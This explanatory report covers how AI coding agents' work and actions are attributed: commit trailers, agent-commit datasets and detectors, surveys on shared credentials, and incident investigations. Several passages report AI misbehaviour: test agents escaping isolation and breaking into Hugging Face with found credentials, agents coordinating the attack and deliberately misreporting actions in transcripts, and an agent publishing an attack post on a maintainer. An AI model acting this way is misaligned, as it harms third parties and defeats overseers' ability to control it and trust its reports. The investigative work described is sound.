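GitHub shows the people or programs named in a commit's "Co-authored-by" trailer as co-authors. A colleague can then see that an agent was involved even when the author field contains a person's name. But the trailer, like the author field, is text that anyone can add, edit or delete. It usually doesn't identify the agent's run or the person who asked for the change.

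Settings largely determine whether the line appears. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that users or administrators can switch off the trailer in Cursor, an AI code editor. Squash-merging a pull request, which combines its commits into one with a new message, may also remove a trailer. For the faulty run, a squash merge would turn five edits into a single commit, so the team would have to edit by hand to reverse the deletion and keep the rest.

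Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI wrote a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, and nobody could tell from the repository who was right.

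Labels can also appear on work that no agent touched. In March 2026 Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that names Copilot as co-author of commits with AI-generated code. The setting was off by default. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that a Microsoft product manager proposed switching it on for everyone, and that a colleague merged the change on 16 April without a release note or a notice to users. *WTF*, from the German technology publisher heise, describes complaints from several users that Copilot appeared as co-author when they hadn't used it.

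Microsoft stopped adding the Copilot trailer by default again. The developer who had merged the change explained that some customers expected the feature and that many similar tools did the same. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who feared that the trailer would suggest they had used an AI tool their company hadn't approved. Someone studying commits from those weeks can't assume that Copilot wrote part of every commit with a Copilot trailer.

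### Counting agents' work on GitHub

Researchers who want to know how much code agents write depend on the same labels. The best-known collection, AIDev, contained 456,535 pull requests when *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it in July 2025. By February 2026 it had roughly doubled, to 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the collection, explains that AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, by labels that agent platforms attach to pull requests and by commit metadata.

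Other researchers use longer lists of clues. *Agentic Much?* (2026) covers 63 coding agents with 79 rules about authors and co-authors, 93 about files that agents leave in a repository, 20 about branch names and 4 about labels. A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and some agents include their own name in the branch name. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searches author and co-author fields for agent names and finds 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. The search ignores capitalization because some agents write the trailer as "Co-Authored-By".

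How many agent commits a search finds depends on which clue it uses. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories in several ways. By late 2025 they had found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its bot account alone found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. Most of the rest could be identified only by a trailer or a similar line in the commit message.

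They also compared their commits with AIDev's pull requests:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

These gaps are too large to be explained by the few months' difference between the periods. Khosravani and Mockus attribute them to how people use the agents. Codex and Cursor usually deliver work as pull requests, and squash merges then remove traces of the agent from the commits. Claude Code mostly commits directly. The commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests in AIDev. Some use leaves almost no trace in either commits or pull requests. Copilot settings files were present in 92,276 projects in December 2024, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed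 signs of Copilot.

The searches also produce false matches. When the two researchers checked samples by hand, every match based on a bot account was correct. Matches based on signatures in commit messages were correct in 75% of the October 2025 sample and 90.5% of the April 2026 sample, an increase partly due to an improved search pattern. Searches of author names can mistake people named Claude for the AI agent.

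Khosravani and Mockus report that agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. They counted only projects with at least one labelled agent commit, so the share across all projects would be lower. Horikawa and colleagues examined 1,226 established public repositories and found that 5.9% of the commits they tested from June 2025 to August 2026 carried an agent's signature. Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% in June 2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. They left out Codex because they couldn't identify its commits with their rules.

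Apart from false matches, all of these figures are minimums for agents' involvement, because "human" in such counts means only that nobody found a sign of an agent. Horikawa and colleagues cite an earlier check of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled as human, of which 5.0% contained an agent's identifier. That check could find only agents that had left a trace. Small errors matter because so many commits are labelled human. If agents wrote just 6% of them, agents' true share in the 1,226 repositories would be about twice the 5.9% that carried a signature.

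Horikawa and colleagues also removed agents' names and trailers from commits and trained detectors to recognise agents' work from what remained. The best detector scored a labelled agent commit higher than a human one in 86% of random pairs. But human commits are far more common, so most of the commits it flagged would be labelled human. Among 1,000 commits, 59 of them labelled as agents' work, it would flag about 88. Around 29 of these would carry an agent label and 59 a human one. Some of the flagged commits labelled human may be agents' unlabelled work, so the detector could be better than these figures suggest, but nobody can tell from the data.

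The detectors relied mostly on the length of commit messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. Among commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, one detector did barely better than chance on Claude Code. An agent told to write short messages would be very hard to find this way. People's commits are also becoming longer, which narrows the difference.

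Detectors work worst on agents they weren't trained on. In one test, a detector was trained on four of five agents and kept the score threshold that had worked best for those four. It then found 0.5% of the commits by the fifth, Claude Code. A company that builds its own agent and lets it commit under employees' names would probably face a similar problem, since no public dataset contains labelled examples of that agent's work.

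## How common are shared and borrowed credentials, and why do teams use them?

Agents that use shared or borrowed credentials are hard to count because the version history doesn't identify them. Most figures on how common this is therefore come from surveys that ask people how their organisation's agents log in.

The most detailed survey is by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that promotes good security practice in cloud computing. It questioned 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and Baron (2026) wrote up the results in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*. One question asked which identity an agent typically has when it performs an action:

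- 52% said an application or workload identity, which belongs to a piece of running software;
- 43% said a shared or generic service account;
- 36% said a dedicated identity for the agent;
- 31% said a human user's identity;
- 12% were unsure.

Respondents could give several answers, so the shares add up to 174%. The shares are percentages of organisations, so a company with one agent on a shared account and fifty on their own accounts could be part of the 43%. The survey didn't count agents, so it doesn't establish the claim in the report's heading that most agents "borrow" an identity.

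Because of the overlap, the share of organisations that have agents on shared accounts, let agents use a person's identity, or do both could be anywhere from 43% to 74%. It is 43% if every organisation that lets agents use a person's identity also has agents on shared accounts, and 74% if no organisation does both. A workload identity can also hide which agent acted when several agents run inside the same application.

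Another question suggests that shared accounts are the main arrangement in fewer places. When asked what determines an agent's access, only 11% said a shared or generic account, while 23% said the permissions of the person making the request and 18% said the agent's own permissions. But this question was about what agents may do, and an agent with its requester's permissions could still appear in the log under a shared account.

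### Can two thirds of organisations not tell agents from people?

The survey became better known for another result: 68% of respondents said their organizations could not clearly distinguish AI agents from humans. That result was the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), and the Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) repeated it a month later.

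In Baron's detailed findings, 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, and the 68% is everyone else. That would include people who can tell them apart in most cases as well as people who can't do it at all. The executive summary and the press release leave out the word "very". Also, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents. If they answered this question too, few of them probably chose "very clearly".

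The press release similarly subtracts the 15% who said their organisation didn't use agents in production and reports that the other 85% do. That can't be right if 18% have no agents.

The same respondents were also asked whether they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator. Their answers were more reassuring, with 69% agreeing (25% strongly and 44% somewhat). If the percentages for both questions cover all respondents, at least 37% agreed here but did not answer "very clearly" to the other question.

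These answers are compatible. If the log lists docs-connector, an administrator can't tell at a glance who or what made the edit, but may find Ben's request in the connector's own records. The question about tracing is also broader, covering either the initiator or the context of an action, so someone who can find the workflow but not the person could reasonably agree.

Between a quarter and a third of respondents gave the most confident answer to each question, and about two thirds thought they could trace an action at least to some extent. This supports the claim that most organisations' records don't separate agents cleanly from people, but not the claim that two thirds can't find out who acted. Respondents didn't have to trace an actual edit, so even the 69% may be too high.

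An earlier survey by the Alliance had similar results. It collected 285 responses in September and October 2025 for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, which Strata Identity commissioned. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all their environments, 46% could in only some, 9% couldn't at all and 16% were unsure. The 28% is close to the 25% who strongly agreed in the Aembit survey, and the combined 74% is close to the 69% who agreed at all. The Alliance ran both surveys among the same kind of professionals, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be from two unrelated organisations.

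Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, reported a lower figure for a harder question in its press release *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). Only one in eight of 900 senior technology leaders could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

### What the other surveys asked

In the press release for the Strata survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 44% of respondents "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. In its own article, Strata reports the same percentages as current use and adds that 35% rely on shared service accounts. Either way, the 44% is a poor measure of sharing, because a team can give each agent a different static key.

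Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed far more people for its 2026 report. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か* (2026), 30.1% of the 8,953 respondents let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients, and 39.7% had not yet addressed credentials and identity for agents. Ordinary API clients are other programs that call the service, so the 30.1% resembles the docs-bot arrangement more than an agent with Ana's token. Only 25.1% of organisations had agents in production, so if both figures cover the same respondents, some of those who reported sharing must have meant trials or plans.

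| Survey | Who answered | Shared or borrowed credentials | Own identity for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Aembit (Baron) | 228 IT and security professionals | 43% shared or generic service account; 31% human user's identity | 36% |
| Alliance for Strata (Strata) | 285 IT and security professionals | 35% shared service accounts | no comparable figure |
| Postman (ITmedia) | 8,953 developers, architects and executives | 30.1% same credentials as ordinary API clients | about a third |
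| Gravitee | 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK | no comparable figure | 17% |

Postman's "about a third" comes from Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026). Differences in wording explain part of the spread in the last column. Baron's 36% could include organisations that give a dedicated identity to only some of their agents, whereas Gravitee counted those that give one to each agent. But Postman's figure also refers to every agent and is about twice Gravitee's, so who was surveyed probably matters too.

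### How far to trust the figures

Aembit and Strata sell identity products for agents. Each paid for its survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Postman sells Passport, and Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how the company used it to control agents' access to its own APIs. All these companies benefit if buyers believe that agents' credentials are poorly managed. Their respondents may still have answered truthfully, but a sponsor can influence the choice of survey questions and which results come first in its press release.

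A random sample of 228 people would have a margin of error of up to about 6.5 percentage points either way. The Aembit survey's 228 respondents chose whether to answer, so its error could be much larger. Postman's surveys show how much the mix of respondents can change from year to year. In the *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), 43% were from the Asia-Pacific region and 20% from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A year later the shares were 22.0% and 43.8%. The share who called their organisation fully "API-first", meaning that it designs the API before the software around it, fell from 25% to 17.7%. Companies may have changed their habits, but the change in respondents could also explain the drop. The 2025 report also can't show whether credential sharing has become more common, because its chapter on agents measures developers' worries, not which credentials their agents use.

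Respondents may not know the answer. A third of those in the Aembit survey couldn't say how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials. Borrowed credentials are especially easy to miss because the log shows only the person. The 31% figure for agents using human identities could therefore be too low, even though the survey's sponsor stood to benefit from a high number.

Nudge Security, another vendor, analysed anonymised records from its customers' systems, which are better evidence than survey answers. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. Some platforms gave agents a dedicated account, but agents often used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who set them up, or a connection that a team shared. This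 confirms that the practice occurs, at least among one company's customers, though the article doesn't give a figure for how often.

### Why teams share and lend credentials

The surveys measure several conditions that could lead a team to share credentials, but the claim that these conditions do lead to sharing rests mostly on argument.

Speed is the most obvious reason. According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two NIST staff members, a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version of an agent working. Running the agent on a developer's computer under the developer's own account is similarly convenient, and companies are under pressure to show results from AI. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement, though NIST has the advantage of not selling an identity product.

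There are figures on the work involved. Baron asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent:

| Time per agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than one day | 17% |
| One to three days | 23% |
| Four to ten days | 20% |
| More than ten days | 7% |
| Unsure | 32% |

Among those who gave an estimate, the median was between one and three days, and 40% said four days or more. At one to three days per agent, Ana's team would need six to 18 days for all six agents, whereas an administrator can paste docs-bot's key into six settings pages in minutes. Baron suggests that shared accounts may become a "pragmatic" shortcut for this reason. That is plausible, but the estimates are for authentication in general, so we can't tell from them how much extra work a separate identity takes. A shared key also needs secure storage and regular replacement.

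Carelessness alone may not explain why teams share credentials. In Postman's survey, as reported by Help Net Security, API-first companies were more likely to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each and give each its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. Postman's researchers caution that this is only a correlation, and that the API-first group includes many executives and directors who may not know what their teams do.

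The 43.2% figure may also be wrong. ITmedia gives the same percentage as the share of fully API-first companies that have agents in production, compared with 16.7% of the others. This may be a coincidence, or one of the articles may have mixed up two results. If both figures are right, API-first companies are 2.6 times as likely to have agents in production but only 1.9 times as likely to share credentials, so they might share more simply because more of them have agents.

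Price could also discourage separate accounts. Many collaborative services charge per user, so a team of four people that creates accounts for six agents might pay for ten seats instead of four. This is an inference from how software is priced, and the survey figures above don't measure how often price affects a team's decision.

Some platforms have no account type for agents, so an employee who builds an agent there has to connect it through an existing login or key. Strata, which sells an alternative, claims more broadly that teams share human credentials with agents because "no alternative exists". That is hard to reconcile with the Aembit survey, in which 36% of respondents said their organisations use dedicated identities. NIST says that companies can already handle many cases with OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for giving each running program an identity that other systems can verify.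 It finds consumer services harder, because a company has little control over an agent that a customer brings and may not be able to tell it from the customer. In the Strata survey, 45% named the lack of identity standards as a concern, but that doesn't show how many products lack an account type for agents.

Unclear ownership might also contribute, since a team that doesn't know who issues identities to agents may use whatever account it already has. According to Baron, security teams are mainly responsible for agents' identity and access in 28% of organisations, developers or engineers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity specialists in 9%. Different organisations therefore give the job to different departments, which the report describes as "fragmented" responsibility, but each of those departments may be a clear owner. Only 9% said there was no clear owner. Gravitee's result is more worrying,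 because fewer than one in ten organisations had formally made a named person accountable for what their agents do. Neither survey shows that organisations without a clear owner share credentials more often.

Existing login standards are hard to apply to an agent that serves a whole team. South explains that OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, were designed for one user authorising access at a time. Suppose the drafting agent takes requests from everyone in the team's chat channel, but only Ana, not Ben, may open the salary file. If the agent uses Ana's token, Ben could ask it for salaries, and if it uses Ben's, it can't help Ana with the file. The developer could make the agent switch tokens depending on who asks, but it may still have Ana's answer in its memory when Ben asks the next question. A service account with access to the team's ordinary documents is much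 simpler to set up, even though it hides who asked.

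## How have investigators traced agents' actions in real incidents?

In real incidents, investigators have found that the names attached to agents' actions were false, shared or tied to no known person. They relied instead on details that systems record for other purposes, such as the network address and time of a request.

### Narrowing down ten suspects

In the earlier example, ten equally likely agents share a key, which leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty about which one acted. The log entry might also contain a network address and a client identifier, or "user agent", which is a short text that calling software sends to describe itself. If the address belongs to a server that runs four of the ten agents, and only two of those four send the text in the log, two candidates remain.

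| Evidence | Agents on several servers with several clients | All ten agents on one server with one client |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | 10 candidates, 3.32 bits | 10 candidates, 3.32 bits |
| Key and address | 4 candidates, 2 bits | 10 candidates, 3.32 bits |
| Key, address and client | 2 candidates, 1 bit | 10 candidates, 3.32 bits |

The last column describes a common arrangement, in which a company builds its agents from one template and runs them on one cloud server, so they all have the same address and client. Agents that work through a connector have the same problem, because the workspace records the connector's address and client instead of theirs.

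A clue can also increase the uncertainty. In the earlier example where one agent makes 70% of the calls, the entry lacks 1.83 bits. If the address rules out that agent and leaves four of the others, each has a 25% chance and the entry lacks 2 bits. The team no longer has an obvious suspect, but it avoids blaming the wrong agent. If the address instead leaves the busy agent and three others, the chance that the busy agent made the call rises to 87.5%.

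The team could choose between the last two candidates by comparing the time of the edit with the times when each one ran. If both were running then, the team would need their transcripts. A transcript records what an agent read, what the model wrote and which actions the agent took, so the team could search it for the deleted clause.

If nobody saved the transcripts, the model provider may still have the text the agents sent and received. But the provider also identifies its customers by API key, so if all ten agents share one company key, only the text can show which agent was responsible.

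### An intruder with an AI agent's credentials

Salesloft, a sales software company, offers an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers connect to Salesforce, where they keep contacts and support cases. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, an intruder used compromised OAuth tokens associated with Drift to export customers' Salesforce data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The intruder's requests reached Salesforce under the identity of the Drift integration.

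User agents and connection sources helped separate the intruder's requests from Drift's own. *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*, from Daily Security Review, lists four user agents that analysts linked to the theft. Two belong to general-purpose Python tools that many harmless scripts also use. The other two came from custom tools, although one, "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", sounds like Salesforce's own command-line program. The intruder also connected through Tor and rented cloud servers.

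ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, advised firms to search their logs for these clients and for Tor addresses, and to check sign-ins by Drift's app. A Python client alone would prove little, but one that used a Drift token from a Tor address is strong evidence that someone other than Salesloft made the request. The intruder deleted query jobs to hide the theft, but according to SecureWorld's *Salesloft Drift Breach Exposes Salesforce Data at Top Cyber Companies*, customers could still review Salesforce's logs.

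Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed the intruder's steps from 9 to 17 August. The earliest was a request at 11:51 on 9 August that tested a customer's token. Its user agent was Trufflehog, an open-source program that searches for leaked secrets.

Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft ended, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. The Record reports that Salesloft had already cut Drift's connections to Salesforce for all its customers. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) recounts that Cloudflare had received more information and begun a full investigation by 25 August. Cloudflare published its findings in early September.

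The investigators could describe what the intruder did but not identify who it was. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* gives two labels for the intruder, Google's UNC6395 and Cloudflare's GRUB1. Analysts can use such a label to group activity that seems to come from one source without knowing who is behind it. The article reports that the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

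### An agent with its own account and no known owner

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the pull request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, have adopted the lobster as a mascot, so crustacean emoji in the account's profile suggested that it ran on OpenClaw.

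The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and had its own accounts, so GitHub's record identified it correctly. But outsiders didn't know who operated it. In Reid and colleagues' terms, causal attribution was fairly easy but principal attribution failed.

Shambaugh examined the timing of the account's GitHub activity, in an analysis reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into this period. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was doing the work by hand, but a person could have ordered the attack in a single message.

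He also examined what hours of the day the account was busiest, but learned little from this. The agent often responded to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement on the agent's blog, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that someone wrote it separately in a word processor. The writer evidently had access to the blog, but this doesn't confirm their account.

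In a later post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%. He gave 20% to the operator having directed or approved it and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. One reliable yes-or-no answer could nearly settle the matter, but he had no activity logs beyond GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no provider had a complete record, and any one provider's logs might not have covered the hours in question.

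### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents in these tests escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, which they had found exposed online, and later credentials from Hugging Face's own systems. Checking the credentials would therefore have led investigators to uninvolved users or to Hugging Face's own machines.

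Hugging Face noticed the break-in when it correlated unusual signals in its security data. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events and had concluded that autonomous agents were responsible, but they didn't know which model the agents used. Staff had first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the attack commands in it triggered the providers' safeguards, which blocked the work. They then used an open-weight model on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that Hugging Face says would usually take days.

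Hugging Face published a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated 9 to 13 July, from logs on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the attackers had used. They then compared these actions with Hugging Face's own logs.

OpenAI had the agents' records but hadn't connected them to the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

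On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced it to the hacking tests and found that the agents had stored files in an account at another company. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which compared notes with them:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
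- The hostname of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The account where the agents had stored files had appeared there too.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two unrelated intruders can hold copies of the same secret. OpenAI said only that, given the credentials, a common incident was possible. Adding the server's name and the storage account makes coincidence hard to believe.

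The two companies connected the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI seven days after the last recovered action and four days after the public disclosure. The alert on 19 July came from attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and those attacks had not contributed to the break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible.

The agents had used an outside application as a relay, and Hugging Face corrected its account of that application on 30 July. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a still-unidentified third party had deployed it.

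### Finding one agent among 1,200

Once the agents were identified as OpenAI's, it was clear which company was accountable for them, but not which agent had done what. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's internal package server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

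Account names were little help here. Many agents had used one shared credential for the package server until OpenAI removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July. According to Willison, agents found a way to exchange messages two days later that required no login. The agents used names such as PHASEONE10841 in their messages, but they had chosen these names themselves. A sender could enter any name, as with the author field of a Git commit.

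Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had found by searching for mentions of the message board. To test how complete the set was, they took 100 random messages and searched it for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the set captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

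The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when the actions happened and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

The investigators also estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had deliberately misreported. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered other records. A transcript is therefore better evidence if the team can compare it with a log that the agent could not change.

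Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, often containing many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in API credits, and these agents made mistakes. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request with a harmless-sounding commit message. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

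Several agents contributed to the attack, so better transcripts still wouldn't have identified a single culprit. PHASEONE10841 appealed on the board for Hugging Face credentials, another agent found some and posted them, and others used them. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI's researchers had started the runs, but the requests to attack Hugging Face came from other agents. This is close to what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, although many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

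### When the run is over and its transcript is gone

OpenAI's investigators could read what the agents had done because the transcripts still existed weeks later. A company investigating a short-lived agent has only the evidence it saved while the agent was running, according to a commentary in SC Media.

Suppose the drafting agent ran in a temporary container, which the software deleted along with the transcript when the run finished. On Friday the team still has the revision without the cancellation clause and a log entry for docs-bot at 14:07. It may also find Ben's request in a chat channel at 14:05. That is a good lead, but another agent with the same key could have made the edit at 14:07.

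The team also can't tell whether the agent judged the clause unnecessary or followed a comment from the supplier, because no record remains of what the agent had read.

Ben could start the drafting agent again and ask it what happened. A new run has no record of an earlier one unless the software saved notes, but the model may still produce a convincing explanation. In one comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised readers not to rely on it.

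People can destroy evidence while cleaning up after an incident. In a conference talk on investigating GitHub incidents, McCarthy (2025) listed deletion by both defenders and attackers among the common difficulties. Services that copy GitHub's public activity have gaps, so investigators can't count on finding deleted items there. For this reason, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the crabby-rathbun account.

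OpenAI faced a similar problem when handling an earlier compromise of its package server. It took the server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage, then switched to a fresh one, which no longer held the agents' old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. Ana's team could make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale if it deleted and reinstalled a faulty agent before copying its files.

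### Which incidents become public

We can't tell from these three cases how often investigators succeed, because few incidents become public and dramatic ones are more likely to. The Drift incident affected hundreds of customers, the break-in at Hugging Face involved two well-known AI companies, and Shambaugh had a blog and a strong reason to write about the agent. A team that finds a clause missing from a supplier contract will probably restore it without telling anyone.

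Investigators also put more effort into serious incidents. Few companies would spend $400,000 to find out which agent changed a contract. But Ana's team has fewer agents to check, and its four members can ask each other who requested an edit.

Outsiders used stolen credentials at Hugging Face and in the Drift case, and an outsider's IP address or client can look unusual. An agent in Ana's own browser shares her address and client, so in an ordinary office, the method that exposed the Drift intruder could fail to tell the agent from Ana.

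Most of the published evidence also comes from people with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI reported on its own agents, and Shambaugh was the target of the attack he investigated. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before publication.

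## Does giving each agent its own account solve the problem?

Investigators traced the agents in these incidents through addresses, server names and transcripts. A team can avoid some of that work by giving each agent its own account. If the drafting agent had one, the workspace's log would contain this line:

```
Tue 14:07  user=drafting-agent  action=edit  file=supplier-contract
```

The team now knows which of its six agents deleted the clause. When all six used docs-bot's key, the entry lacked 4.58 bits of the information needed to identify both the agent and the requester. It still lacks 2 bits, because any of the four people could have made the request. The team can also cancel the drafting agent's key without stopping the agent that updates prices.

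An agent can have its own account and still not be traceable to a person. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had its own GitHub account, but outsiders couldn't find out who ran it. An agent's account therefore also needs a named owner, its own permissions, a visible label and an off switch.

### Setting up the account

An administrator might set up the drafting agent like this:

1. She creates the account and a key that no other agent or person uses.
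2. She records Ana as the owner, who answers for the agent and knows how it works.
3. She lets the account edit the supplier folder but not the price lists. If a price changes later, the team can rule out the drafting agent without studying its behaviour.
4. She marks the account as an agent, so that colleagues see a label beside its name.
5. She suspends the account and checks that the agent's next edit fails.

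In Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity system that covers agents, owners manage an agent's configuration and sponsors are accountable for its purpose and access, according to *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor, but owners are optional, and an owner can be a program's identity instead of a person's. A team that looked up only the owner of a faulty agent might therefore find another piece of software.

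New agent identities in Entra start with limited permissions from a "blueprint", a template for creating agents. Microsoft says the agent, its owner or its sponsor can then request more. So on the day of a faulty edit, the agent may have had different permissions from those the administrator chose in step 3.

In Google Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated "flows" without code, a flow runs with its owner's identity but has only the permissions its task requires. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, explains that Google generates a separate OAuth client ID, the identifier of an app, for a flow. A flow that only sends emails can't open files in Drive, even if its owner can. Administrators can suspend all flows at once or withdraw one flow's access to a single service.

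### Changing the owner and removing the agent

Suppose Ana moves to another department in June and Ben takes over the drafting agent. The administrator should record the date of the change as well as Ben's name, because questions about an edit from May should still go to Ana. The administrator should also replace the key, since Ana may have kept a copy.

An account that doesn't depend on anyone's login keeps working after its owner leaves, so a team can easily forget to do any of this. Microsoft offers automated workflows that update an agent's sponsor or deactivate the agent, according to its product announcement. A Studio flow is tied more closely to a person. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists deletion of the owner's account as one reason a flow is turned off. This prevents ownerless flows, but a flow that the whole team relies on may stop when one person leaves.

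Renaming an account can make its earlier actions harder to find. Google warns that after an administrator renames a user, searches of the Drive log don't return results under the old name. If the same happened with an agent's account, someone who searched for "drafting-agent" after it was renamed "contract-agent" would find nothing and might conclude that the agent had never edited the contract. Giving each account a permanent identifier avoids this.

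To retire an agent, the administrator should first suspend its account and cancel its key, and delete the account only when nobody needs it to understand old edits. Microsoft says Entra has a "soft delete" for agent identities and automatically cleans up related objects. Nobody should reuse the name for a new agent, because the history would then show two agents as one.

### What GitHub, Google and Microsoft record

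GitHub keeps the fullest record of the three for its own agent, Copilot. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot is the author of each commit it makes and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. The commit message also links to the session log. If Ben had asked Copilot to shorten the contract, a colleague could find his name and the session log from the commit that deleted the clause, without an administrator's help. However, the link is a trailer at the end of the commit message, so a squash merge might remove it.

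Administrators of large organisations get similar information. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that mark an event as an agent's, name the person who initiated it and, if a session caused it, identify the session. Administrators can search the last 180 days, so they couldn't trace a clause that was deleted in January if nobody noticed until October. These records are for Copilot. If the team built its own agent and gave it an ordinary GitHub account, the agent's developer would have to record who made each request and which run carried it out.

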